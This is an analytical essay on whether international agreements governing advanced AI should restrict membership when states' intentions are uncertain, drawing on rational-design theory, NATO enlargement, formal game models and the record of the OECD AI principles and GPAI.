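# Restrictive membership in international AI agreements when states' intentions are uncertain

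## What restrictive membership means and why theory links it to uncertainty

An international agreement or organisation has restrictive membership when its entry rules keep out some states that want to join. The G7, for example, is limited to a few rich countries, while the United Nations admits almost every state. According to one theory in political science, the more uncertain states are about what others want, the harder they will make it to join.

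Governments negotiating an agreement on advanced AI, perhaps a promise to test powerful models before release or a limit on how fast companies develop them, have to decide whether to admit a state they distrust. Once admitted, that state may collect the benefits and cheat, but if it is left out, it goes on developing AI under no shared rules, and the agreement may miss the systems that worried its founders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a survey of bodies that states might set up, notes that rules may matter most for countries whose firms are at the frontier of AI development. It also notes that aligned countries may prefer to form a club, which makes decisions easier but may make it harder to enlist other countries later.

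### Membership as a choice

The theory comes from Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. They define an international institution as an explicit arrangement, negotiated among international actors, that requires, forbids or permits some kind of behaviour. The definition covers the World Health Organization and also diplomatic immunity, which has no staff or headquarters. It excludes tacit understandings, such as one between two rivals. An AI agreement could therefore be a treaty with inspectors or a few pages of published commitments.

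Their central claim is that states design institutions to solve particular cooperation problems, so differences in design follow from differences in the problems. Membership is one of five design features they study, along with the scope of issues an institution covers, how far it centralises tasks, who controls its decisions, and how flexible its rules are.

The theory depends on distinguishing membership from the number of states a problem involves. The number is a given. It includes every state that affects the others or is affected by them, and it also reflects how unequal those states are. Many countries produce some oil or copper, for example, but only a few dominate production. Negotiators then decide the membership. They can leave out a country with strong AI companies, but they cannot make it irrelevant to AI risk. Koremenos and colleagues discuss a hypothetical future treaty on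 the sale of cloned human organs and ask whether it should admit only countries with advanced medical industries. One practical reason they give for including more countries is that excluded states might evade or undermine the rules.

According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the restricted bodies that took up AI mostly kept their existing membership rules, which were based on economic standing (the G7, the G20, the OECD) or geography (the EU, the Council of Europe, the African Union). Koremenos and colleagues allow for this by treating past membership decisions as constraints on later ones. But because states did not set the existing rules with AI in mind, the current membership of AI bodies is poor evidence of what states would design if they started afresh.

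### Three things a state can be unsure of

"Uncertainty" covers several different conditions, and the theory expects different designs from each.

A state is uncertain about another's behaviour when it cannot see whether that state is keeping its commitments. For example, if states agree not to pursue technologies for biological or chemical weapons, a state that honours the ban may have no way of knowing whether the others do.

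Uncertainty about the state of the world means not knowing the facts that determine an agreement's effects. For example, several states claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and they would have to negotiate a settlement without knowing how much oil is there or what it will be worth. With AI, the unknowns are what the technology can do, how dangerous it is, and what effects a given policy would have.

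Uncertainty about intentions means not knowing what another state wants, or what Koremenos and colleagues call its "preferences". Their example is India's nuclear testing, which other governments could read as a bid for dominance over Pakistan or as a defence against China. Asking a state what it wants does not settle the question, because states often have reason to misrepresent their intentions in both words and actions.

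Issues combine these kinds of uncertainty in different proportions. Koremenos and colleagues describe most environmental problems as involving enormous scientific uncertainty and much less doubt about what governments want. In the late Cold War, each superpower knew a good deal about the other's forces and much less about its purposes. AI involves a lot of each kind of uncertainty. A government can be unsure whether a rival's data centre is running a forbidden training job, whether that job would have been dangerous, and whether the rival ever meant to comply.

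### The conjectures on membership

Koremenos and colleagues offer three conjectures about membership. Conjecture M1 is that membership becomes more restrictive as the enforcement problem grows more severe, the enforcement problem being the strength of each party's incentive to cheat. They measure it by how much a state must value the future before keeping the agreement is worth its while, and the textbook version of the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma shows how that works. Two states gain R each year while both comply. A state gains T in a year when it cheats and the other complies, and each gets P a year once the agreement has collapsed, with T > R > P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next year's gains relative to this year's. If one violation ends the agreement for good, permanent compliance is worth R/(1 − δ) and cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance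 pays when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, a state needs a δ of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating. If T, the payoff for cheating, rises to 11, the state needs a δ of at least 0.8. The threshold depends on the issue's payoffs, not on how patient the states are, so agreements are harder to reach on some issues than on others.

A high threshold should lead to fewer members partly because cheating gets harder to contain as a group grows, a result that goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. Koremenos and colleagues also borrow a point from George Downs and David Rocke about states that may be unable to comply. Each time one member of a three-state treaty breaks the rules, the other two must suspend their own cooperation to punish that state. If each member independently had a 5% chance of violating the treaty in any year, a pact of two would get through the year intact about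 90% of the time, and a pact of ten about 60%. Restricting the benefits of cooperation to members, as a club does, also gives states a reason to meet the conditions for joining.

The club argument works only where members can keep the benefits to themselves. An alliance can deny protection to outsiders, but a treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer also benefits states outside it, so excluding them does not stop them from free riding. An AI agreement could provide both kinds of benefit. Members could reserve shared test results or access to chips for one another, but if their restraint made a catastrophe less likely, outsiders would be safer too. An outsider's accident could also still harm the members.

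M1 also rests on an assumption that may not hold well for AI. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states value future dealings enough to make cooperation possible, and in a footnote they set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm everything else. If a few months of secret work could secure a lasting lead, T would be huge and there might be no later rounds in which to punish anyone. Restricting membership would do little to solve either problem.

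Conjecture M2 is that membership becomes more restrictive as uncertainty about intentions grows. If an agreement has demanding entry requirements, a state that values its goals will accept them, while a state that plans to cheat will find them too burdensome. The World Trade Organization, for instance, requires applicants to bring important domestic economic rules into line with its own. Game theorists call the ideal result a separating equilibrium, in which only cooperative states join and joining therefore reveals their intentions. If the requirements are too light, membership reveals nothing. If they are substantial, a refusal to join is also informative, and Koremenos and colleagues read a refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a clear signal to other states.

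The conjecture M2 concerns a membership requirement that a distrusted state could meet if its intentions were good, so it doesn't quite imply that states should exclude whomever they distrust. A rule that China could never satisfy, whatever it wanted from AI, would keep China out without revealing anything about Chinese intentions. Such a rule might have other merits, but it would need to be justified by them.

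Koremenos and colleagues hold that membership rules may reduce uncertainty about preferences but not about the state of the world. Admitting only states of proven goodwill does not tell members whether next year's models will be dangerous. For that problem, they point to other design features, such as a central body that pools information or terms that members can renegotiate as they learn. How relevant M2 is to AI therefore depends on which kind of uncertainty is the main obstacle to an agreement.

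Under Conjecture M3, by contrast, membership widens as conflict over who gains grows more severe. Two rivals who compare their gains may reject a bargain that would benefit both because one would gain more. This problem shrinks quickly as more parties join. More parties also make more trades possible, so a state that does badly with one partner can do well with another.

M1 and M3 can conflict. When states have strong incentives to cheat and also disagree sharply over how to divide the gains, M1 implies a small membership and M3 a large one. AI may well pose such a problem between great powers. Koremenos and colleagues see a solution only in a more complicated design, such as one that restricts membership to deal with cheating and adds issues to balance the gains.

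The word "conjectures" is deliberate. The claims are generalisations from a common rational-choice framework, and although the article cites close variants that other scholars have formally derived, it contains no proofs of its own. Each conjecture varies one feature of a problem and holds the rest constant. They also differ in some of their premises. M1 draws on reasoning about public goods, in which everyone has the same goals, whereas M2 assumes that some states have different goals. Other contributors to the special issue then tested the conjectures against actual institutions. The conjectures are primarily predictions about what purposeful states will do. Whether a government would be wise to restrict membership of an AI agreement takes further argument, above all about what the excluded state would do next.

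### Who builds frontier AI

For AI, the excluded state that matters most would be the United States or China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counts the notable models of 2025 by country: 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, picked the models by hand, so the proportions are rough, but no plausible correction would bring a third country level with the first two. Companies, rather than governments or universities, built nearly all of these models.

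Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese developers include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

American models are ahead, though estimates of the lead vary by measure. On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. More recent estimates from 80,000 Hours and from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also fall between six and seven months, though they may well rely on much of the same data. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026)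 puts the leading American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That need not contradict the other estimates, since a small difference in score can take months to make up. With a lead of about half a year, American companies can set the pace, but China is too close behind to be treated as a bystander.

That gap is also why arguments about slowing AI down keep returning to China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. Anyone who accepts this will want either China inside an agreement or a much longer lead. Qian doubts that any lead would feel long enough, and thinks the anxiety comes more from ill-informed ideas about Chinese strength than from measured capability. ChinaTalk disputes the premise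 on different grounds, arguing that Chinese developers gain so much by following closely behind American ones that they would otherwise be thirteen or fourteen months behind, and that the United States could therefore regulate on its own. If that is right, an agreement with China is less urgent than Amodei's reasoning suggests, though it would still be the only way to put Chinese developers under common rules.

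In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both sides' statements, reported in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next summit, in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but added that their interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before that summit, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). So the most prominent arrangement between the two leading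 AI powers has no entry test, despite deep doubts about intentions. It hardly counts against M2, though, because it requires so little that neither side has much to cheat on.

Governments and scholars have proposed five main answers to the question of whom to admit. The first is to admit states that commit to principles such as human rights and democracy, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes as making common values a condition of admission. The second is to admit the allies and strategic partners of the states that lead the arrangement. The third is to admit states that meet a capability threshold, based on factors such as the research they run or the AI compute they hold, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. The fourth is China's proposal for WAICO itself, which would have no such test and would let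 states take part without subscribing to any political model. The fifth is for the leading rivals, the United States and China, to reach an agreement first and bring in everyone else afterwards.

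## The case for screening: an entry price that only cooperative states will pay

In Conjecture M2, an entry rule is a form of screening, a way to tell cooperative states from exploitative ones. Both kinds of state will promise to comply, because a promise alone doesn't require them to do or give up anything. Screening works by setting an entry price, something a state must do or give up to join.

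Koremenos and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Michael Spence, who used it to explain why employers care about education. A degree can identify capable applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as capable people find it easier to get. An entry price is wasteful in a similar way, because it burdens the very states that founders want as members. Founders accept this only because they don't know which states to trust. If they knew, they would admit those states without an entry price.

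### When an entry price separates states

Let b be what a cooperative state gains from joining and k what it costs that state to get in. Let B and K be the same quantities for an exploitative state. Each state joins if its gain exceeds its cost, so the price separates them when

b > k and B < K.

Suppose a cooperative state gains 10 from an AI agreement and loses 3 in staff time and exposed trade secrets by accepting inspectors. An exploitative state gains 6, since it cares less about common safety, and loses 9, because inspectors may find what it is hiding. The cooperative state comes out 7 ahead and joins, while the exploitative state would end up 3 worse off and stays out. This works only if inspections are intrusive enough to deter the exploitative state but not the cooperative one. If they were a third as intrusive, the losses might be 1 and 3, and both states would join. If they were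 four times as intrusive, the losses might be 12 and 36, and neither would join.

If membership brings access to other members' models and test results, an exploitative state's gain from joining rises from 6 to 12, because it wants that access badly. The gain now exceeds its cost of 9, so both states join and membership does not show which one is cooperative.

Founders could respond by making inspections 50 percent more intrusive, which would raise the burden to 4.5 for the cooperative state and 13.5 for the exploitative one, and again only the cooperative state would join. A flat fee, such as a contribution to a joint budget, distinguishes less well between the two because it takes the same amount from each. A fee of 5 would work here, because the cooperative state's net gain from joining is 7 before the fee and the exploitative state's is only 3. But if access were worth 20 to the exploitative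 state, its net gain would be 11, and any fee large enough to deter it would also deter the cooperative state. A flat fee can separate the two only when the cooperative state has the larger net gain.

This makes it hard to choose which benefits to offer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes plans to attract signatories with a joint research laboratory that pools talent and resources. Such offers raise b, but they also raise B, possibly by more. The benefit that exploitative states value least is probably the lower risk of catastrophe, which a club can't withhold from non-members. The benefits it can reserve for members (models, chips, research) tend to be the ones an exploiter would join to get.

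The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with civilian nuclear technology, which gives states a reason to join even if they do not intend to comply. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to commit to the treaty generally stay out rather than sign and disobey, as we would expect if the treaty screens out uncooperative states. But Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and then secretly pursued nuclear weapons.

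### When the test makes mistakes

Real entry tests sort states imperfectly. A cooperative government may refuse inspectors because its parliament objects, and an exploitative one may accept them because it expects to hide its activities. Suppose that 90% of cooperative states and 30% of exploitative states pass a test, and that founders initially give each state a 50% chance of being cooperative. Out of 100 states, 45 cooperative and 15 exploitative ones get in, so the probability that a member is cooperative rises to 45/60, or 75%. Five cooperative and 35 exploitative states stay out, so the probability that an outsider is cooperative falls to 5/40, or 12.5%.

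Whether 0.75 is enough depends on the stakes. If cooperating with a trustworthy state gains 4 and exploitation by an untrustworthy one costs 6, then cooperation at a level of trust t pays when

4t > 6(1 − t), that is, when t > 0.6.

The test lets founders cooperate with the states that pass. They would otherwise refuse to cooperate with anyone, because trust is 0.5.

Trust has this value only if the founders would themselves keep a bargain with a partner they trusted. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China are in that position over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It models the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides do best if both hold back, but each should race if the other does. In a one-off Prisoners' Dilemma, a state gains by cheating even a partner it trusts completely, so screening would find no cooperative states. Whether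 the race is a trust dilemma depends on how likely it is to cause war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. A government that thinks these risks are small will see a Prisoners' Dilemma, and other states will see that government as an exploiter.

The same test does much less for the states that founders trust least. Passing it triples a state's odds of being cooperative, so a state that starts at a probability of 0.2 reaches only about 0.43, still short of the 0.6 needed for admission. Founders would exclude a state that starts below one third whether or not it passed. Once trust exceeds about 0.91, founders do better without the test, because the good partners it turns away are worth more than the protection it gives. M2 therefore fits best in the middle of the range, where founders are unsure.

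Higher stakes require a more selective test. If exploitation caused a loss of 60 instead of 6, trust would have to exceed about 0.94. Starting from even odds, a test that 90% of cooperative states pass could let through at most 6% of exploitative ones. Some AI agreements may well have stakes this high, since one violation could do far more harm than many years of compliance would do good.

### NATO enlargement and the state left outside

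The best-known application of M2 to a real institution is Kydd's (2001) *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, published in the same special issue as the conjectures. Kydd uses game theory to analyse NATO's decision to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The analysis involves the alliance, the candidates and Russia.

NATO's members were initially unsure which former communist states would be reliable partners, so they set conditions for joining. Candidates had to democratise, put their armed forces under civilian control, and resolve border disputes and quarrels with neighbours over ethnic minorities. Koremenos and colleagues add that candidates had to bring their forces up to agreed standards.

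These conditions helped distinguish cooperative governments from aggressive ones because they were harder for aggressive governments to accept. A government that hoped to recover land from a neighbour would have to abandon its claim before it received any protection, while one with no such ambition gave up much less by settling the border. Aggressive states also benefit from a powerful alliance's protection, perhaps more than cooperative ones do, so a cash payment could not have separated the two as well as the border condition did. The states that met the conditions showed themselves to be the more cooperative candidates, and NATO could then work with them more closely.

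According to Kydd, the conditions also led governments that wanted to join to act more cooperatively. This benefit is separate from identifying governments that were already cooperative, because a state that settles a dispute only to gain admission has still settled it, though its motives may be no clearer than before.

Meanwhile, enlargement damaged trust between NATO and Russia. Kydd describes a dilemma for any security community, in which each new member widens the area of mutual trust, but the states still outside may see a growing and potentially hostile alliance. The evidence that reassured NATO about Poland did not reassure Russia about NATO. Even a good test of the candidates therefore did not prevent the harm, which came from the enlargement that the test made possible.

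Because of the trust threshold, a small change in belief could have a large effect. Suppose Russia also needed a trust of 0.6 to cooperate, and enlargement lowered its trust in NATO from 0.65 to 0.55. Russia would stop cooperating altogether. On the figures above, each new member is worth an expected 1.5 to the alliance (0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6), so three are worth 4.5. If cooperation with Russia had been worth more than that, enlarging would have left the alliance worse off even though its entry test worked.

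According to the summary of *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2003), the article's book version, states cooperate less with those that were unwilling to pay the price. This is the intended result when refusal accurately signals uncooperative motives. But states that stay out for other reasons, such as the five cooperative outsiders in the example, are penalized for a motive they don't have, and they may come to trust the members less in return.

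The same summary calls NATO enlargement a "perfect example" of M2's logic. The case is better evidence that the mechanism can operate than that states generally follow it. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that Kydd contributed a good deal to the project that produced the conjectures, so the case was hardly an independent test. The half of the article about Russia may matter more for AI, because the state outside an AI club could be one of the two that build most of the leading models.

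### Formal models of AI agreements

Recent formal models of AI agreements have often omitted uncertainty about states' intentions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in frontier development between a leading power and a follower. Each decides whether to enter, pays to monitor the other, and may advance in secret. Both sides' payoffs are known, so each is uncertain only about the other's behaviour. The pause can last until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's illustrative example, that takes 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause fails from the start. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a two-player model of a moratorium on superintelligence, treats the danger of unaligned AI as an objective quantity that both players face. It leaves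 to future work the case where states hold different beliefs about that danger and can't see each other's beliefs.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) model uncertain intentions with a game about how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use a decisive military advantage from AI to threaten the rival's survival. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first chooses how costly a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If the rival holds off, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth V to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one.

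This model is about reassurance, but it also applies to membership if the signal is an entry price and the rival's decision to hold off is admission. Suppose that c = 4, V = 5, and the signal is a sunk cost, which the United States pays at the start and never recovers. A restrained United States would pay up to 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 9, because it would avoid the war and also get to exploit its advantage. The aggressive type would therefore pay any price that the restrained type would. Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two, and that spreading the cost over later years doesn't help if the United States must pay it whatever it does. The flat fee in the earlier example failed for the same reason once access to models became valuable enough.

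A penalty that falls only on a state that exploits its advantage works better. If the penalty is at least V, here 5, neither type exploits, and the rival is safe without learning which type it faces. The penalty must be higher, at least V + c, here 9, to make the aggressive type refuse the terms and so reveal itself. An aggressive United States must also prefer an immediate war to holding its advantage unused. Patell and Guest suggest that a government might have this preference if it feared that the rival would soon build powerful AI of its own. Such governments may exist, but a membership rule that relies on them is fragile.

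The penalty result weakens the link between demanding terms and M2. An agreement can set strict terms that both types of state accept and then follow, in which case the terms secure good conduct but reveal nothing about intentions. There would still be a reason for strict terms, but it would be the temptation to cheat, which is the subject of M1.

Intentions can also change after a state passes an entry test, so the information from the test can go out of date. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained United States turns aggressive with some probability before it gains its advantage, for instance because new leaders take office. If the rival would lose 40 from exploitation and 4 from war, a probability above one in ten makes war its better choice, even after a convincing signal.

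These results depend on an exploitative state having a decisive advantage to gain. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, and argue that reassurance becomes much easier when rivals are unsure about it. An agreement on testing models before release would give an exploitative state far less to gain, so an ordinary entry price might separate cooperative states from exploitative ones quite well.

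### What an AI agreement could charge

Of the demands in proposals for AI agreements that could serve as entry prices, inspection comes closest to meeting the separating condition. Koremenos and colleagues note that a state reveals something about its goals merely by agreeing to inspection by a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, before any inspector has reported. The exploitative state's cost of 9 might stand for a 45% chance that inspectors catch it, multiplied by a loss of 20 if they do. If the chance were only 20%, the cost would fall to 4, and the exploitative state would join in the original example, where it gains 6. The cooperative state's cost stays at 3 either way. So a state's willingness to accept inspection reveals little unless the inspectors are good at finding violations.

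But inspection can also burden a state with nothing to hide. Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security. Patell and Guest see a similar problem in AI, where a developer that opens itself to verification may help its rivals build more capable systems. If exposure raised the cooperative state's cost from 3 to 11, the state would refuse, and founders would mistake it for an exploiter. Inspection therefore probably works better among states that don't fear one another, which need it less, than between the United States and China.

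Chip reporting would require each state to declare its AI compute. Declarations alone would do little to screen out exploitative states, which could leave data centres off the list. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, combines declarations with physical counts of chips and audits of data centres, and confines training runs to the audited sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has the United States and China each run its own verification effort. It also borrows from nuclear treaties a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and signals collection. That promise would burden a state with several hidden sites much more than a state with none, so requiring it helps founders screen out exploitative states.

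Inspectors could count a state's chips accurately and still know little about what it will do with them next year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a state in an agreement based on verification could suddenly defect and restart the race. It compares agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are mechanisms built into AI chips that could limit how owners use them. A state that accepted such limits would give up some of its ability to break out of the agreement, which would be a greater sacrifice for a state that planned to do so. Patell and Guest report an estimate that the technology may still need several years of development.

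Incident disclosure looks like the weakest candidate, and it might even deter honest states more than exploitative ones. An honest state with many AI companies and a free press would have a long list of embarrassing failures to report. An exploitative state could report two or three minor ones, and outsiders would struggle to know what it had left out. Disclosure may be well worth having for safety, but a state's willingness to promise it reveals little about its intentions.

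Requiring changes to domestic law has a precedent in the World Trade Organization's demands on applicants, described in the previous section. Laws are public, and repealing them takes a later government time and some political effort, which helps a little with the problem of changing intentions. However, a government that controls its courts can pass a law and ignore it. Whistleblower protection, which the draft superintelligence treaty discusses, is more promising than most legal requirements because a state running a secret project has more for its engineers to expose. It would do little in a country where engineers don't trust it.

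*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes another legal demand, a certification scheme that requires states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The cost to a state depends mainly on whom it trades with. The restriction could be ruinous for a cooperative country that sells a lot to uncertified states, while an exploitative country with few such customers could happily accept it. The rule would therefore show which states can afford to lose those markets, but very little about how they intend to use AI.

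Patell and Guest also consider escrow, in which a state hands over valuable assets and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. Of these entry requirements, escrow has the most suitable form, because in principle a state that complies loses nothing. But there are large practical obstacles. If powerful AI produced enormous growth, assets that look valuable now might seem trivial later, and a state with a decisive advantage might take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it detected a violation, so that an aggressor would have to attack the holder and its original target at the same time.

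## Membership by shared values: the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

Governments have already tried choosing partners on AI by a values test, which admits states that commit to stated principles such as human rights and democracy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, has published AI principles that other states may endorse, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) admits states that endorse them. Neither body requires measures such as inspections or escrowed assets, which might deter an uncooperative state from joining. Supporters of these bodies mostly favour choosing members by their values for reasons other than keeping out uncooperative states.

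### The case for like-minded groups

Governments that agree on what AI should be used for can start by negotiating details, while those that disagree about, say, state surveillance must first settle the dispute or draft text that avoids it, and may end up with an agreement that commits them to little. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, therefore expect like-minded economic and security alliances to achieve the deepest cooperation on AI. They also think that small, motivated groups move faster. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar case for selective membership for some tasks but leaves others to universal bodies such as the UN.

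Kerry and colleagues' main example is the G7, which twice acted early on AI before a much larger group took up its work. In 2016, Japan proposed that G7 ministers study AI, when most national governments had not yet addressed the subject. The G7 passed the work to the OECD, whose members adopted their AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then drew on those principles. In 2023, some months after ChatGPT's release, the G7 began the Hiroshima process on generative AI, and it had a code of conduct for developers by the end of the year.

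This is good evidence that such groups act quickly, but weaker evidence that they agree on deeper rules, because the principles and the code are both voluntary. A binding treaty on AI came instead from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states.

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, accepts that a larger body may take longer to reach a common understanding before it can act. But a narrow group also amplifies its members' views. Other states may feel forced to join an arrangement that suits them badly to avoid isolation, and a later decision to admit or refuse a state can become a political provocation. Stix thinks that pooling efforts in a club may be reasonable for states that believe their approach to AI is better for everyone, but leaves open whether they are right. The Carnegie Endowment paper adds that dissatisfied governments may create rival bodies,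 and China has since proposed one with no values test.

### How a state adheres to the OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations to governments. One principle concerns respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The others cover inclusive growth, transparency, safety and accountability. The recommendations include funding research and training workers.

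OECD members adopted the AI Principles at a ministerial meeting, and non-members may also adhere to them. Adherence is a political commitment that is not legally binding, and the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry out the recommendations. The text has no provision for inspecting or expelling an adherent.

According to Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, 42 countries, including the United States, approved the principles at the outset. By December 2023 there were 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024). China and Russia were not among them. The EU brought the number to 47 by May 2024. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes it as one of ten non-members to have adhered. Together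 with the 38 members and the EU, that would make 49 adherents, although the OECD's overview page still gave 47 in January 2026.

The OECD's main check on adherents is a survey in which national officials report their AI policies twice a year. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which adherents and the EU had reported 850. The OECD takes this volume as a sign of adherents' commitment, but more than 20 jurisdictions that had not adhered were also filing reports, so the burden of reporting does not fall only on adherents. Governments also have their own reasons for publishing AI strategies, and one that ran an abusive surveillance programme could still report its research grants and training schemes.

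So endorsement probably reveals very little about a state's intentions. Suppose that 95% of cooperative states and 90% of exploitative ones would endorse the principles. If founders initially give a state a 50% chance of being cooperative, its endorsement raises that to about 51%. The hypothetical test in the previous section, which only 30% of exploitative states passed, raised it to 75%.

### How GPAI chose its members

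Canada and France developed GPAI through the G7, at first as an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. It began in 2020 with 15 members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The United States approved the OECD principles in 2019 but was the last G7 country to support GPAI, which American officials had feared would be too restrictive. It joined in May 2020, citing rivalry with China as one reason. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that shared democratic principles were important for countering China's use of technology against civil liberties. This explanation fits M2 poorly, because Kratsios sounded confident about what Beijing wanted, and a government that feels sure of another's intentions doesn't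 need a test to discover them.

Under GPAI's published procedure for later applicants, a minister or authorised ambassador signed a letter explaining why the country wanted to join and endorsing the OECD's values. A state that had not adhered to the Recommendation could instead endorse principles annexed to GPAI's terms of reference. A steering committee assessed the applicant's commitment to these values, its record of promoting responsible AI grounded in human rights, and the expertise of its AI specialists. The members' ministers then decided by a two-thirds vote. The application template limited the reasons for joining to 500 words, and financial contributions were voluntary. GPAI grew to 29 members under this procedure.

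GPAI's members shared values but still disagreed over how to run the partnership. According to a GPAI concept note (2024), the agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a replacement. They extended the old arrangement by six months and asked a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a solution. The group proposed either a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's own work on AI. Members chose the merger, but one then wanted further assurances about the budget and about equal treatment for countries outside the OECD.

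The merger took effect in July 2024 and added every OECD country that had not already joined GPAI. This was GPAI's biggest expansion, from 29 members to 44 countries and the EU, and the new members joined through the OECD without applying individually.

The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets out somewhat stricter rules for new applicants. They must now adhere to the Recommendation itself, show an active role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. After joining, they must keep meeting these conditions and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to keep a candidate out. Under the old two-thirds rule, a candidate could have joined even if nine of the 29 members had voted against it.

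GPAI now has 46 member countries and the EU. The countries are the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined most recently, in February 2026. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so the existing members either accepted its adherence as sufficient evidence of democratic values or gave more weight to other factors.

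GPAI is very cheap to join by the entry-price test. The flat fee of €20,000 a year would deter an exploitative state only if it valued membership at less than that, and membership is probably worth much more. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) presents the accession as part of the kingdom's effort to shape global AI governance, and the consensus rule gives every member a veto over GPAI's decisions, including the admission of others. An uncooperative government might value that veto more than a cooperative one would. Nominating experts tests a country's capacity but reveals little about its aims. The human-rights condition could deter exploitative states if members applied it strictly, but Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that they don't.

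GPAI therefore restricts membership through its members' veto. The veto lets members act on what they already believe about an applicant, but unlike a burdensome entry requirement, it may teach them nothing new. Members also cannot infer much from the absence of China and Russia, since either government might have no interest in GPAI, or might expect a veto and so not apply.

Joining the OECD itself is far more demanding. Costa Rica began the process in 2015 and became a member in 2021. An account published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, describes reviews by 22 OECD committees and major reforms, including criminal liability for companies that bribe foreign officials and a register of shareholders. Such demands could in principle screen applicants, since a government that profits from corruption loses more from them than an honest one does. But they concern economic governance much more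 than AI. They may also be a poor test of democratic values. OECD Watch's *New civil society guide on influencing the OECD accession process* says the traditional process gave these values little attention and concentrated on opening up investment markets. The OECD has more recently named human rights and the rule of law among the values that guide its decisions to open accession talks.

### China, Russia and the G20

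In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. The G20 principles kept the passage calling for respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Kratsios later described shared democratic principles as a counter to China, which had already accepted much the same wording.

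China's government could welcome the G20 text without changing any policy because the principles are general, nobody enforces them, and the government already calls its own political system a democracy. Its agreement would have looked the same whether or not Chinese leaders were sincere.

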